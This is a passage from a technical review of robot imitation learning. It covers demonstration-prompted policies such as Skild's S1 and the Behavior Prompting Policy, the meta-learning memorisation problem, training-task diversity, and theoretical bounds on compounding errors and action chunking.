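The other model is S1, from Skild AI. According to *Introducing S1*, the company specifies every pretraining task only through a demonstration, which may come from a different scene, camera angle or body. To predict the right actions, the model has to infer the demonstrator's goal, which objects match those in the demonstration, and how far the task has progressed. This extends the approach of Duan and colleagues to far more data and to human video.

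After one video demonstration, S1 performs tasks that take up to ten minutes. Skild showed it potting a plant, cooking a pancake, making filter coffee and assembling a kit, none of which it had trained on. The robot started its attempt at potting the plant 11 minutes after recording of the demonstration began.

Skild trained one kind of policy to follow demonstrations and another to follow written instructions, using 1,000 to 100,000 hours of data. Both used the same data, computing power and network, except for the part that processes the prompt. On familiar tasks, the language policy led 53% to 43% with 1,000 hours, but the demonstration policy overtook it as the data grew. On unseen tasks, the demonstration policy reached 66% with 100,000 hours, compared with 9% for the language policy.

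The early result makes sense because a video contains far more detail than an instruction, and a model with few examples can memorise that detail. With more data, the detail becomes useful. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, gives the example of putting away groceries. The instruction leaves out where the milk goes and how the jars should stand, but a demonstration shows both.

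The 66% is a success rate for individual steps. When a step failed, a person fixed the problem so that the robot could attempt the next one. If a task had ten steps, each with an independent 66% chance of success, the robot would complete the whole task without help less than 2% of the time. This example shows how much lower a whole-task rate can be than a per-step rate. It doesn't estimate S1's performance, because real steps differ in difficulty and S1 often retries after a mistake. GEN-1.5's 59% is for whole tasks, which were much shorter, so the two figures can't be compared.

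Skild also fine-tuned the language policy on the unseen tasks, using between 1 and 2,000 demonstrations. The policy reached 86% with 2,000, and Skild estimated by interpolation that it would need about 380 to match the 66% that S1 reached with one. Prompting with a single demonstration therefore requires far less data collection, but someone who needs reliable performance on one task still does better by fine-tuning on many. The demonstration policy might have needed fewer than 380, because it started with much higher success on these tasks, but Skild did not fine-tune it.

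#### How far the scene can change

Skild tested robustness by changing the scene in five levels:

| Level | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Objects moved by 15 cm and turned by 30° |
| 3 | Objects moved by 30 cm and turned by 45° |
| 4 | Different objects with the same uses, at different heights |
| 5 | Half of the actions need the opposite arm |

The first test measured changes from the training conditions. At level 5, the language policy's success fell by up to three times as much as the demonstration policy's. Skild explains that a user can give the demonstration policy a video that suits the new scene.

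The second test kept the training conditions fixed and changed the scene relative to the demonstration. Moving or replacing objects had little effect, but success dropped considerably at level 5, when the demonstration showed the wrong arm. Skild says S1 treats a demonstration as a goal, not a path to copy. In its example, a person in the video dropped an egg too early and made a mess, while the robot did the same step in a controlled way. The level 5 result suggests that this is only partly true. The policy can adjust the details of a movement, but it still depends on the video for its general plan for the task.

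#### How new the tasks are

Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, says in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (Wessling, 2026) that the company searched its millions of hours of data for any example of flipping and found none. This is good evidence that the complete motion was new, but parts of it, such as sliding a flat tool under something and turning the wrist, may have been familiar. Pathak answered "Not quite" when asked whether the technology was ready for people's homes.

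### Emergence or deliberate training

Judging from these models, a robot might learn to use a prompt by predicting actions across enough varied activity, or it might need training on tasks that it can't identify without the demonstration.

GEN-1.5 is the strongest evidence for emergence. Its prompts jump suddenly from the demonstration to the current scene, and although its pretraining contained no such jumps, the model could still use the demonstration. Other kinds of model have shown similar abilities. Google DeepMind's *Video models are in-context learners* describes video generators that improve at visual tasks as the prompt includes more examples, with no change to their weights. Di Palo and Johns found that GPT-4 Turbo could continue gripper paths without any robot training, and did so better than earlier GPT models.

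Broad pretraining doesn't guarantee this ability. Astra has had far more general training than ICRT, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments it did worse with a demonstration than without one. Training to predict actions in robot data isn't always enough either, since ICRT failed completely when trained only on DROID.

The evidence for deliberate training is more controlled. Changing only which actions counted in the loss raised ICRT's score from 22.5% to 79.2%. HOST's success on new tasks tripled when training matched each part of the video to the corresponding part of the robot's run. Skild's comparison shows that training with demonstrations scales much better to unseen tasks than training with instructions. It doesn't show that deliberate pairing is necessary, because Skild, unlike Generalist, did not train a third model on unpaired recordings.

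The two explanations may also describe the same process. Suppose a warehouse worker puts an item in a box every eight seconds. A 30-second recording contains three or four repetitions, and a model can predict the later ones more accurately by using the first as an example. Ordinary prediction then rewards learning from a demonstration, even though nobody arranged the data for that purpose. Generalist suggests this as one possible cause. Another is burstiness, the tendency for the same things to appear close together in time, which researchers have linked to in-context learning in language models.

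If repetition is the cause, a model trained on the same data without repeated activities should lose much of the ability. Generalist hasn't reported such a test. GEN-1.5 shows that a developer doesn't have to design the training around demonstrations, but the data may still need to contain examples that work like demonstrations.

Huang and colleagues distinguish broader motor skill from a broader ability to learn from teaching. A larger data set improves both, so success rates alone can't show how much a robot learned from a demonstration. A robot that has opened thousands of containers may open a new jar after a demonstration mainly because it is good at opening containers. Keeping the scene the same and changing only the demonstration would show how much the robot had learned from it.

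## Which training tasks make a policy use its demonstration

As the ICRT experiments suggested, a policy learns to use its demonstration only if doing so lowers the training error. Suppose a scene contains three objects, and the robot is equally likely to have to pick up any of them. The demonstration then supplies log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits about which object to pick up. A policy that ignores it can do no better than give each object a probability of one third, for a cross-entropy of 1.58 bits per choice. A policy that uses it can reduce this to zero. With only one object in the scene, using the demonstration does not lower the cross-entropy.

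Real data sets usually mix scenes that reveal their task with scenes that don't. If nine scenes in ten reveal their task, reading the demonstration saves only 0.158 bits per run on average. The saving is also concentrated in a few steps, because once the arm has started towards an object, its own recent motion reveals the goal. This is how Chang and Gupta's policy came to follow its first step more than the video. If the first of 12 steps reveals the goal, the other 11 don't train the policy to use the demonstration. A written instruction that names the object also makes the demonstration unnecessary.

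### The memorisation problem

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, named this failure the *memorisation problem*. In the notation used here, memorisation is complete when

π(*a* | *o*, *d*) = π(*a* | *o*)

for every demonstration *d*. Their definition covers any meta-learner, and says that its prediction shares no information with the examples of the new task once the test input and the trained weights are known.

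In one experiment, a network estimates how far an object has turned from a reference orientation. Each object is a separate task with its own reference, which the network can work out from a few labelled images. But with only 50 training objects, the network can also memorise all 50 references, recognise the object in the test image and ignore the labelled images. This works on new images of the training objects, so an ordinary test for overfitting would miss the problem. It fails on a new object, because that object's reference can only be worked out from the labelled images.

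Tasks are *mutually exclusive* if no single function can solve them all without the examples. Image classification benchmarks achieve this by shuffling the labels between tasks. Shuffling isn't always possible, though. Yin and colleagues describe a system that recommends medicines from a patient's symptoms and history, where assigning prescriptions at random would make no sense. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) adds that designing mutually exclusive tasks takes a lot of work and has to be redone for each problem. Robotics researchers usually make tasks mutually exclusive by arranging scenes that allow several of them, as Fu and colleagues did for ICRT.

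For methods that change their weights, Yin and colleagues describe a test that measures accuracy on the training tasks *before* the update. If that accuracy is already high, and accuracy on new tasks is low, the network has memorised the training tasks.

Their remedy penalises the information stored in the weights. A network that memorises must store every object's reference, while one that adapts needs only a method for comparing images. They therefore replace each penalised weight with a random draw from a normal distribution that has a learned mean μ and standard deviation σ, and add a penalty proportional to

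½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The penalty is zero for a weight that is pure noise, with μ = 0 and σ = 1. Reducing σ to 0.01 raises the penalty to about 4.1 nats, or 5.9 bits, which limits how many weights the network can keep precise. The penalty doesn't apply to the weights that process the examples or adapt to them, so the network can use the examples without increasing it.

| Test on new tasks | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
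|---|---|---|
| Orientation error, MAML | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| Orientation error, network that summarises the examples in a vector | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| Accuracy on 20 kinds of handwritten character, MAML | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Accuracy on 5 kinds of photographed object, MAML | 26.3% | 43.6% |

The classification rows use one example per class and fixed labels, which made memorising possible. Without the penalty, MAML did little better than guessing. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, reduced the second orientation error only to 6.86. The gain on photographs is less impressive than it looks, because finding the most similar example scored 41.1%.

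In the orientation experiment, networks that memorised had lower training error than networks that used the examples. A developer who chooses between two trained policies by their training error may therefore pick the one that ignores demonstrations. The strength of the penalty also needs tuning, because the network memorises if it is too weak and can't store what it needs for any task if it is too strong. Yin and colleagues did not test the method on a robot.

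### Swapping the demonstration

Researchers can't compare a policy with fixed weights before and after an update, but they can replace its demonstration with one of another task. In *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026), a robot policy received 20 demonstrations of each of eight new tasks and succeeded in 26.2% of 160 simulated runs. With demonstrations of a different task, it succeeded in 0.6%. The drop shows that the policy depended on its demonstrations, but not that it followed them, since the wrong demonstrations could have disrupted it.

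Liang and colleagues ran a stricter test on JEDI, their policy that compresses demonstrations into a few vectors. They demonstrated one goal in a scene that allowed several and counted how often the robot reached that goal. A version trained only to predict actions reached it in 34.1% of runs. Training that also contrasted demonstrations of different tasks raised this to 69.7%. The full method also contrasts different ways of doing the same task, and it reached 74.9%.

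The 34.1% is low for a policy trained partly in scenes with several possible goals. One likely reason is that half of its training examples included a written instruction, so the policy had less need of the demonstration.

### How many tasks before a model can learn a new one

If only the demonstration specifies the task, a policy has to use it. But the policy can use it only to identify which *training* task it has been given, then repeat the behavior it learned for that task. This is enough for every training task but doesn't help with a new one.

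In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how many different training tasks a transformer needs before it can learn new ones from examples. Each task is a hidden vector **w** of eight numbers. The model sees up to 16 pairs of an input **x** and an output *y* = **w**·**x** + noise, and predicts the output for each new input. Because **w** is hidden, the model has to use the earlier pairs to make its predictions. The researchers varied only the number of different vectors in training.

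They compared the model with two ideal predictors. The first assumes that **w** is one of the training vectors and weights each by how well it fits the examples. The second, *ridge regression*, assumes that **w** could be any vector from the bell-shaped distribution that the training vectors came from. For example, suppose **w** is a single slope, the training slopes are 1 and 3, and a new task has slope 2.5. As the number of examples grows, the first predictor's estimate approaches 3, while ridge regression's approaches 2.5.

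With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. When the number of tasks was fixed below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768), adding more sequences for each task made the model more like the first predictor and worse on new tasks. Above the threshold, adding sequences made it more like ridge regression.

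This complicates the Bayesian account of meta-learning. Only the first predictor minimises the training error, so a network that reached the minimum would never learn to handle slope 2.5. Above the threshold, the transformer solves new tasks because it stops short of that minimum. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training procedure favours the simpler solution, but they don't identify it.

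The threshold depends on the training setup, so robot engineers can't assume the same number applies to them. It fell to between 2¹¹ and 2¹² for a smaller transformer, and roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of dimensions. Stronger weight decay also lowered it but made predictions worse. The warning that extra recordings of the same few tasks can make a model worse at learning others more plausibly applies to robots.

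### Bursty and uneven data

Language models learn to use examples in their prompts even though nobody shuffles the labels during their training. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the training data. They trained a transformer to predict the label of a ninth handwritten character after eight labelled ones. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the labels or look them up in the sequence. They tested for lookup with new characters given arbitrary labels, and for memorisation with familiar characters whose labels weren't in the sequence.

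Training on *bursty* sequences, in which the character to be labelled had already appeared three times, made the model more likely to look up labels in the sequence. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800 had the same effect, because each character became rarer and harder to memorise. Giving a character several possible labels also helped, as did using more varied drawings of it, even though the variation made the problem harder.

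When all characters were equally common, the model learned either to memorise them or to look them up, one at the expense of the other. It could do both when the *n*th most common character's frequency was proportional to 1/*n*, memorising the common characters and looking up the rest. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this 1/*n* pattern.

Recurrent networks of the same size never learned to look up labels when trained on this data. They can learn to use examples when training requires it, as the early LSTM imitators did, so this result is about whether the ability arises without that requirement.

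For robots, the experiment is consistent with the idea that repetition in everyday activity taught GEN-1.5 to use a prompt. It also suggests that many rare tasks help, so rebalancing such data to make every task equally common could remove part of the benefit. None of these studies tested either idea on a robot.

### An ability that can fade

Chan and colleagues noticed that some of their models learned to use the examples but later reverted to memorised labels. Later work has focused on this reversal. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the ability to learn from the examples gave way to a hybrid strategy, in which the model used the sequence only to identify which labels were present and relied on its weights to match them to images.

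Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, explain the drift with two thresholds instead of one. Their transformer reads sequences from a fixed collection of *K* random processes, each with its own probabilities for what comes next. When *K* is below the first threshold, the parts of the network that memorise the collection form before the parts that can estimate the probabilities of an unfamiliar process. Above it, this more general method forms first, but the model still memorises the collection eventually unless *K* exceeds a second threshold, *K*₂, which appears to depend on how many processes the network can store. The general method lasts for a time roughly proportional to 1/(*K*₂ − *K*)², so halving the distance to *K*₂ makes it last about four times as long.

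Two theoretical models show the same broad pattern. In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), the general solution also comes first when tasks are diverse enough, and it lasts longer as diversity grows. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds that training error falls steadily however many tasks there are, but test error rises when there are few. Training error alone would therefore not reveal the loss of the ability, so it makes sense to score a policy on withheld tasks throughout training and keep the version that scores best.

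### Two thousand drawings

All of that evidence comes from experiments with numbers and small images. In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) varied the training tasks of a robot imitation policy. Each demonstration contains camera images, the robot's position and its actions. A person can record one without the robot, using a handheld gripper with an iPhone mounted on it.

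Their Behavior Prompting Policy (BPP) cuts the demonstration into pieces, typically one second long. Each piece contains one observation and all the actions up to the next, which the policy merges into a single vector. A transformer uses the current observation as a query to retrieve the relevant pieces. A second network takes the result and the current observation and generates the next actions by removing noise step by step, as π0 does. BPP trains on pairs of recordings of the same task, as is usual.

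On the original LIBERO benchmark, BPP succeeded 97.5% of the time and a matching policy with written instructions succeeded 96.2% of the time, so this benchmark can't show what a demonstration adds. The researchers therefore built two tests of their own in which the scene doesn't reveal the task.

In *DrawAnything*, the robot has to copy a drawing onto a board turned to a new angle. A program generated 2,000 training drawings from lines, curves, ovals and lifts of the pen, with five demonstrations of each. The test used 50 new drawings made by a person. The score is the average distance in pixels between the robot's drawing and the target.

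BPP had an error of 3.43 pixels, 80.7% lower than a policy that received a picture of the finished drawing. The picture was enough for the training drawings, but on new ones the policy had to infer the order and direction of the strokes. ICRT, which also receives a full demonstration, had an error of 5.07 pixels. Most of that gap comes from the action generator rather than from how the demonstration is used, because BPP's error rose to 4.84 when Patel and colleagues gave it the simpler kind of generator that ICRT uses. On a real robot arm, after training on 1,000 drawings, BPP's error on six new ones was 47.9% lower than that of the policy given a picture.

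*LIBERO-Gen* extends LIBERO's simulated tabletop tasks. In one part, the robot must pick up one of two identical bowls and put it in one of nine places. The training set has about 170 such tasks, and the test uses ten pairings of a familiar starting place with a familiar destination. BPP improved on written instructions by 13.2%.

The other part chains two actions, such as switching on the stove and then putting a bowl on it. The ten test chains are new, but each action appears in training. When training also included the second actions alone, starting from a scene in which the first was already complete, BPP beat written instructions by 10.7%. Without those extra tasks, the gap grew to 20.8%. The instruction names both steps, so the demonstration must help by showing how to carry them out when the scene is in an unfamiliar state, such as with a drawer left open.

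### More tasks or more demonstrations

Patel and colleagues then retrained BPP on different selections of drawings. With five demonstrations per drawing, the error on new drawings kept falling until there were roughly 1,000 training drawings. When trained on few drawings, the policy copied new ones poorly. For the same total number of demonstrations, training on a few demonstrations of many drawings worked better than training on many demonstrations of a few.

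That agrees with the regression experiment, and with Skild's finding that demonstrations began to outperform instructions only as the data grew. It is also the best available evidence for a robot policy, because only the data changed. But a program can generate a new drawing automatically, while a new kitchen task needs objects, a scene and someone to set them up. An engineer with a fixed number of hours may therefore do better with fewer tasks and more recordings of each than this comparison suggests.

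Both the number and the content of the training tasks mattered. Policies trained on simple drawings, with one to three parts, copied complex ones poorly. Training only on drawings with four to six parts gave the best results, though those demonstrations were longer and the data set was much larger.

On LIBERO-Gen, a few hundred training tasks were enough for demonstrations to help. The policy there only has to choose among known objects and places, whereas a drawing can take any shape. Patel and colleagues say that predicting how diverse the training tasks must be for a new kind of task remains an open problem.

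### Three ways to fold a sweater

At the other extreme, they trained BPP on three tasks with a real two-armed robot: folding a sweater's left arm, folding its right arm, and folding it from the bottom up. They used about 150 demonstrations of each task, plus about 1,000 recordings of corrections. The sweater always started flat, so the scene gave no clue to the task, and the demonstration had to supply all 1.58 bits needed to identify one of the three.

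| Fold | Written instruction | Demonstration | Failures with a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left arm | 24 of 25 | 19 of 25 | 4 dropped sleeves, 2 wrong folds |
| Right arm | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | None |
| Bottom up | 25 of 25 | 15 of 25 | 10 wrong folds |

These were familiar tasks with new recordings as demonstrations. In six of the ten wrong folds, the robot competently folded the right arm instead. In the other four, its right gripper correctly took hold of the bottom edge, but its left gripper then moved to fold the left sleeve. All 12 wrong folds are identification failures.

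BPP chose the right fold in 63 of 75 runs, whereas a policy that ignored the demonstration would do so about a third of the time. BPP was therefore using the demonstration, but it seems to have learned an unreliable way of telling three recordings apart. An instruction is the same every time, but demonstrations of one fold differ in length, how the sweater lies and the background. With only three tasks, some of these differences can happen to correlate with the task in the training data, and the policy may rely on them. Such correlations would fail too often to be useful if there were a thousand tasks.

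This explanation is plausible, and Patel and colleagues offer a similar one. The experiment alone doesn't prove it, because they didn't add more kinds of fold to see whether the errors went away. Cloth and two-armed work also differ from drawing in many other ways, and the results come from a single trained policy.

### What the policy takes from the demonstration

The attention weights show which part of the demonstration BPP attends to at each moment. In the drawing task, its attention moved steadily through the recording, always near the point that matched the state of the board. On LIBERO-Gen, it jumped from one event to the next, such as grasping the next object or putting it in place.

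Attention weights don't always show what affects a network's output, but an intervention supports this reading. The researchers erased the last three seconds of a drawing while the robot was working. BPP's attention jumped back to the matching part of the demonstration, then moved forward again. The erasure added 5.48 pixels to BPP's error and 10.47 to ICRT's. ICRT keeps its whole run in memory, including strokes no longer on the board, while BPP keeps only the last few moments.

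They also removed parts of the demonstration. Without the images, BPP could not find its place in the recording, and without the actions, it copied new drawings less accurately. Removing the recorded pen position made no difference, because the images already show it. Keeping fewer than one image per second made the policy much worse at following new drawings. Small flaws mattered less. Recording the demonstration 25% more slowly raised the error by 6%, and adding three pauses raised it by 24%.

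BPP can only learn to copy what the paired recordings have in common. If one "task" in the training data includes two ways of grasping a mug, a demonstration of one grasp will often be paired with actions from the other, and the policy learns to ignore the grasp. Patel and colleagues note that a developer who wants the robot to copy the grasp has to label the two grasps as separate tasks. Even that may not be enough, since JEDI followed the order of steps reliably only after training contrasted the two orders.

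### Where more tasks can come from

If the number of distinct tasks is the main constraint, researchers need a way to produce many of them with little effort. Vosylius and Johns generated them from random movements past random objects. LIBERO-Gen starts from 130 existing tasks, each defined by a file that lists the objects, their starting places and the conditions for success. A program goes through the possible starting places and goals and writes new files. A person still specifies what can be done with each object, for instance that a bowl can be grasped or can hold something.

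Each new task also needs demonstrations. The program takes the grasps from existing human recordings, replays part of a recording where it fits, and moves the arm by script for the rest. It varies the grasp, placement and path, and the simulator checks that the goal has been met. This is easy in simulation, where the program knows the exact position of every object. For the real drawing robot, a script made 4,800 of the demonstrations, but a person had to move the board to a new place for each one. A generator also produces only the kinds of variety its designer thought of, and LIBERO-Gen's new tasks consist entirely of actions that people had already recorded.

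A robot's own attempts can also supply demonstrations. In *Scalable Multi-Task Imitation Learning with Autonomous Improvement*, Singh, Jang and colleagues (2020) observe that a failed attempt at one task may be a successful attempt at another. For example, a robot that tries to pick up a mug but pushes it across the table has demonstrated pushing.

The method first trains a one-shot policy on human demonstrations, along with a network that gives recordings of the same task similar task vectors. The robot then attempts tasks in new scenes, prompted each time by a randomly chosen demonstration. A person labels each attempt only by whether the robot did *anything* useful. The system compares the task vectors of the useful attempts and treats any two attempts with similar enough vectors as a pair of demonstrations of a new task. It adds these pairs to the training data, retrains the policy and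 repeats the cycle.

Singh and colleagues worked with hundreds of pressing, sliding, grasping and placing tasks, and report substantial improvements over ordinary one-shot imitation. Labelling takes little effort because nobody has to name the task. However, the quality of the pairs depends on the task vectors, which come entirely from the first set of human demonstrations. If those demonstrations never distinguished a gentle push from a hard one, the system will pair the two and train the policy to ignore the difference. The robot also has to produce a behaviour by accident before it can learn from it, so the new tasks tend to resemble those it can already do.

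## How execution errors accumulate

A robot can identify the right task from a demonstration and still fail to complete it. Suppose it grips a mug 5 millimetres too high and the mug tilts. The next camera image shows a tilted mug, which no recording contained, so the policy is more likely to make another error, and that error leads to an even less familiar state. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph has no effect on the next.

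### The classical bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* how much these *compounding errors* can hurt performance. Let a run last *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability, averaged over the steps, that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits.

Until its first mistake, the policy passes through the same states as the expert. The probability that it makes a mistake at some point in the run is therefore at most ε*T*. After the mistake, ε gives no information about the policy's behaviour, because it covers only the expert's states. In the worst case the robot never recovers and pays the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, of which there are at most *T*. The extra cost compared with the expert is therefore at most

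ε*T* × *T* = ε*T*².

With ε = 0.0001 and *T* = 100, the chance of a mistake is at most 1%, but a mistake can cost up to 100, so the bound is 1. Doubling *T* raises the bound to 4. Counting only the steps that remain after each possible mistake roughly halves both bounds, but they still grow quadratically with *T*, and in some problems the actual cost does too.

### Expert labels for the policy's own states

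*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, which Duan and colleagues later used for block stacking. In DAgger, the expert labels the states that the policy itself reaches, so the error rate ε is now measured on those states.

Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. Suppose the policy controls the first few steps of a run and the expert controls the rest. Giving the policy one more step changes the cost only if it makes a mistake there, which happens with average probability ε and adds at most *u*. After *T* such changes the policy controls the whole run, so its cost exceeds the expert's by at most *u*ε*T*.

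If *u* is 1, this bound is ε*T*, or 0.01 in the example, a hundred times lower than before. DAgger's full guarantee also includes a constant, which shrinks with more rounds of labelling. The comparison assumes that the policy is as accurate in its own states as in the expert's, which may be harder to achieve because its own states are more varied.

The improvement also depends on whether the expert could recover from a mistake. If a wrong action knocks a block off the table, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is ε*T*² again. Accidents of this kind caused most of the failures on the longest block-stacking tasks.

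DAgger suits the training tasks, where a scripted expert can label as many states as needed. On a new task, the person who gave the demonstration would have to stay and correct the robot, which would remove much of the benefit of one-shot learning.

### When length may not matter

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) challenges the idea that cloning must get worse on longer tasks. It analyzes the probability of a mistake anywhere in a run instead of the error rate per step.

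Suppose a candidate policy would disagree with the expert at one or more steps in 1% of the expert's runs. The chance that 300 recordings include no such run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, however many steps a run has, so 300 recordings are usually enough to reject this policy. The policy would also disagree with the expert in 1% of runs when it is in control, because it follows the same path as the expert until they first disagree.

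For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, Foster and colleagues prove that the loss in reward is at most

8*R* · ln(2*N*/δ)/*n*,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here *n* is the number of recordings, *N* is the number of candidate policies and *R* is the largest possible total reward. If success is worth 1 regardless of how long it takes, the length of the task doesn't appear. If every step can earn a reward, *R* equals *T* and the loss grows linearly.

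The result requires the expert's own policy to be among the candidates and training to use a logarithmic (cross-entropy) loss. The policy must also share its weights across time steps, because otherwise ln *N* grows with *T*. Under these conditions, no method that queries the expert during training can improve on the bound for every set of candidate policies. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the cloned policies worse.

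*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found the opposite in another set of simulated tasks, where length had a strong effect on cloning and a weaker one on DAgger. The paper suggests that this effect comes mainly from a policy class that cannot represent the expert, and less from a shortage of data. This mismatch occurs when the person demonstrating can see or remember things that the robot's cameras miss.

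### Why continuous actions are harder

A robot arm's commands are continuous, so a policy almost never matches the expert exactly. If the expert moves the gripper 2 centimetres and the policy moves it 2.001, the action counts as a disagreement. Nearly every run therefore contains a disagreement, which makes a bound on the probability of disagreement useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) make this objection to both earlier analyses in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, and also prove that small errors can grow exponentially, even in systems that seem easy to control.

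In the main result, the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the effects of any disturbance die away quickly, with or without the expert's corrections. The learner doesn't know how the system responds to commands.

Suppose a robot is *x* centimetres off the demonstrated path, and that without correction the deviation shrinks to 0.9*x* at the next step. In one system, a command *c* adds *c* to the deviation, and the expert uses *c* = −0.3*x* to reduce it to 0.6*x*. In another, the command subtracts *c*, so the expert uses *c* = 0.3*x*. An expert who never leaves the path produces the same recordings in both systems, so a policy trained on them can learn the wrong correction. It would then multiply the deviation by 1.2 at every step, turning 0.1 millimetres into about 91 centimetres after 50 steps.

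The safe choice for the learner in this example would be to make no corrections, but in the construction that Simchowitz and colleagues use, a learner that makes none would fail to match the expert's recorded actions. They prove that the error during an execution of *T* steps can be at least proportional to 1.05^*T* times the error on the expert's data, up to a cap. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and over two million for 300.

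This lower bound applies to any method that learns only from the recordings, if the policy is smooth, chooses each action from the current state alone, and adds no randomness that depends on the state. Policies that break one of these conditions can avoid the bound, as can policies learned from expert recordings that cover a wide enough range of states. If the system itself is unstable, however, in some cases no method can avoid exponential error growth using expert recordings alone.

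### Which assumptions fit a single demonstration

| Assumption | Theory | Fit for a robot with one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| The policy can match the expert's actions exactly | Foster and colleagues | Good for choosing a block, poor for moving the arm |
| The expert's policy is among the candidates | Foster and colleagues | Doubtful for a human expert |
| The policy uses the same weights at every step | Foster and colleagues | Good |
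| Actions are continuous and the dynamics unknown | Simchowitz and colleagues | Good |
| The expert and the system are smooth | Simchowitz and colleagues | Poor when the gripper makes or loses contact |
| The policy is smooth and uses only the current state | Simchowitz and colleagues | Poor for policies that use a history or output several actions |

The continuous theory describes an arm's movements better, while the theory of Foster and colleagues suits decisions such as which object to pick up next. But the exponential result is a worst case and doesn't imply that an ordinary robot arm behaves this badly.

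Neither theory guarantees much from one recording. With *n* = 1, *R* = 1, δ = 0.05 and only two candidate policies, the bound of Foster and colleagues is 35, although the loss cannot exceed 1. For a demonstration-conditioned policy, the recordings of its training tasks could count as data if the demonstration is treated as part of the state. But recordings of the same task aren't independent, so *n* would be closer to the number of tasks, and the guarantee would cover only average performance on similar tasks.

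### Noise in the training data

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical explanation for the noise that Duan and colleagues added during recording. It studies a procedure that disturbs the expert's action as the robot carries it out but records the undisturbed action as the training target.

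A policy's errors also enter the system through its actions, so noise pushes the robot in the same directions that those errors would. It moves the robot farthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the policy gets the most varied data where it most needs them. For smooth systems in which the expert can recover from small disturbances, the researchers prove that error grows at most linearly with *T* instead of exponentially. Their proof uses a mixture of noisy and clean runs, because noisy runs alone drift away from the path the policy should follow.

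On a simulated running robot, this method performed about as well as DAgger, even though the researchers collected all the data before training. The policy failed badly when the noise was large and the disturbed actions were recorded as targets.

For one-shot imitation, noise is most practical in the training tasks, where the model can learn to recover from errors in general, because the person who demonstrates a new task usually records one clean run. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues also caution that random disturbances may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

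### Action chunks

Most current robot policies predict a *chunk* of several actions from one observation, then execute some or all of them before the next observation. The usual explanation for why this helps is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* using a *delayed policy*. It chooses a new action at every step, as an ordinary policy does, but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier.

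| Simulated tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| LIBERO-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On LIBERO, the delayed policy did about as well as chunks or better, without reducing the number of decisions. Old observations help because the robot had made fewer errors by then, so they look more like the training data. For one class of smooth systems, Lazzati and colleagues prove that the worst-case growth in error over *T* steps falls from about 2^*T* to (*k* + 1)^(*T*/*k*) with either chunks or a delay of *k* steps. With *T* = 100 and *k* = 50, it falls from about 10³⁰ to 2,601. The result assumes that the policy can predict the expert's actions accurately that far ahead.

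Delaying the observation also helps the policy copy pauses. In one task, people stopped for several steps after reaching a drawer handle, then pulled. A policy that receives only the current image has no information about how long it has waited, so at each step it may wait or move. An observation from before the pause is a clearer signal of when to start pulling.

The results for Square and Tool Hang, two tasks from the Robomimic benchmark, show that a fixed delay isn't always enough. A chunked policy learns to predict the same action from many earlier observations, and the researchers suggest that it benefits from combining these predictions, much as averaging several models reduces error. Choosing the delay at random at each step uses all of these predictions and recovered most of the benefit of chunks on Tool Hang.

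#### How much of the benefit comes from compounding errors

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, changed the expert instead. Their policy saw two frames, predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them before looking again. With human demonstrations of a simulated furniture assembly task, it did best when it executed six. With a scripted expert whose actions depended only on what the policy could see, it did best when it executed one. Adding pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script made it useful again to execute more actions at a time.

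They then tried to reduce compounding errors with a version of DAgger, but three rounds of 40 corrections hardly changed the best number of actions to execute. The amount of data mattered more when there was little of it. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the simpler script did best when it executed four actions, but with 200 or more it did best with one.

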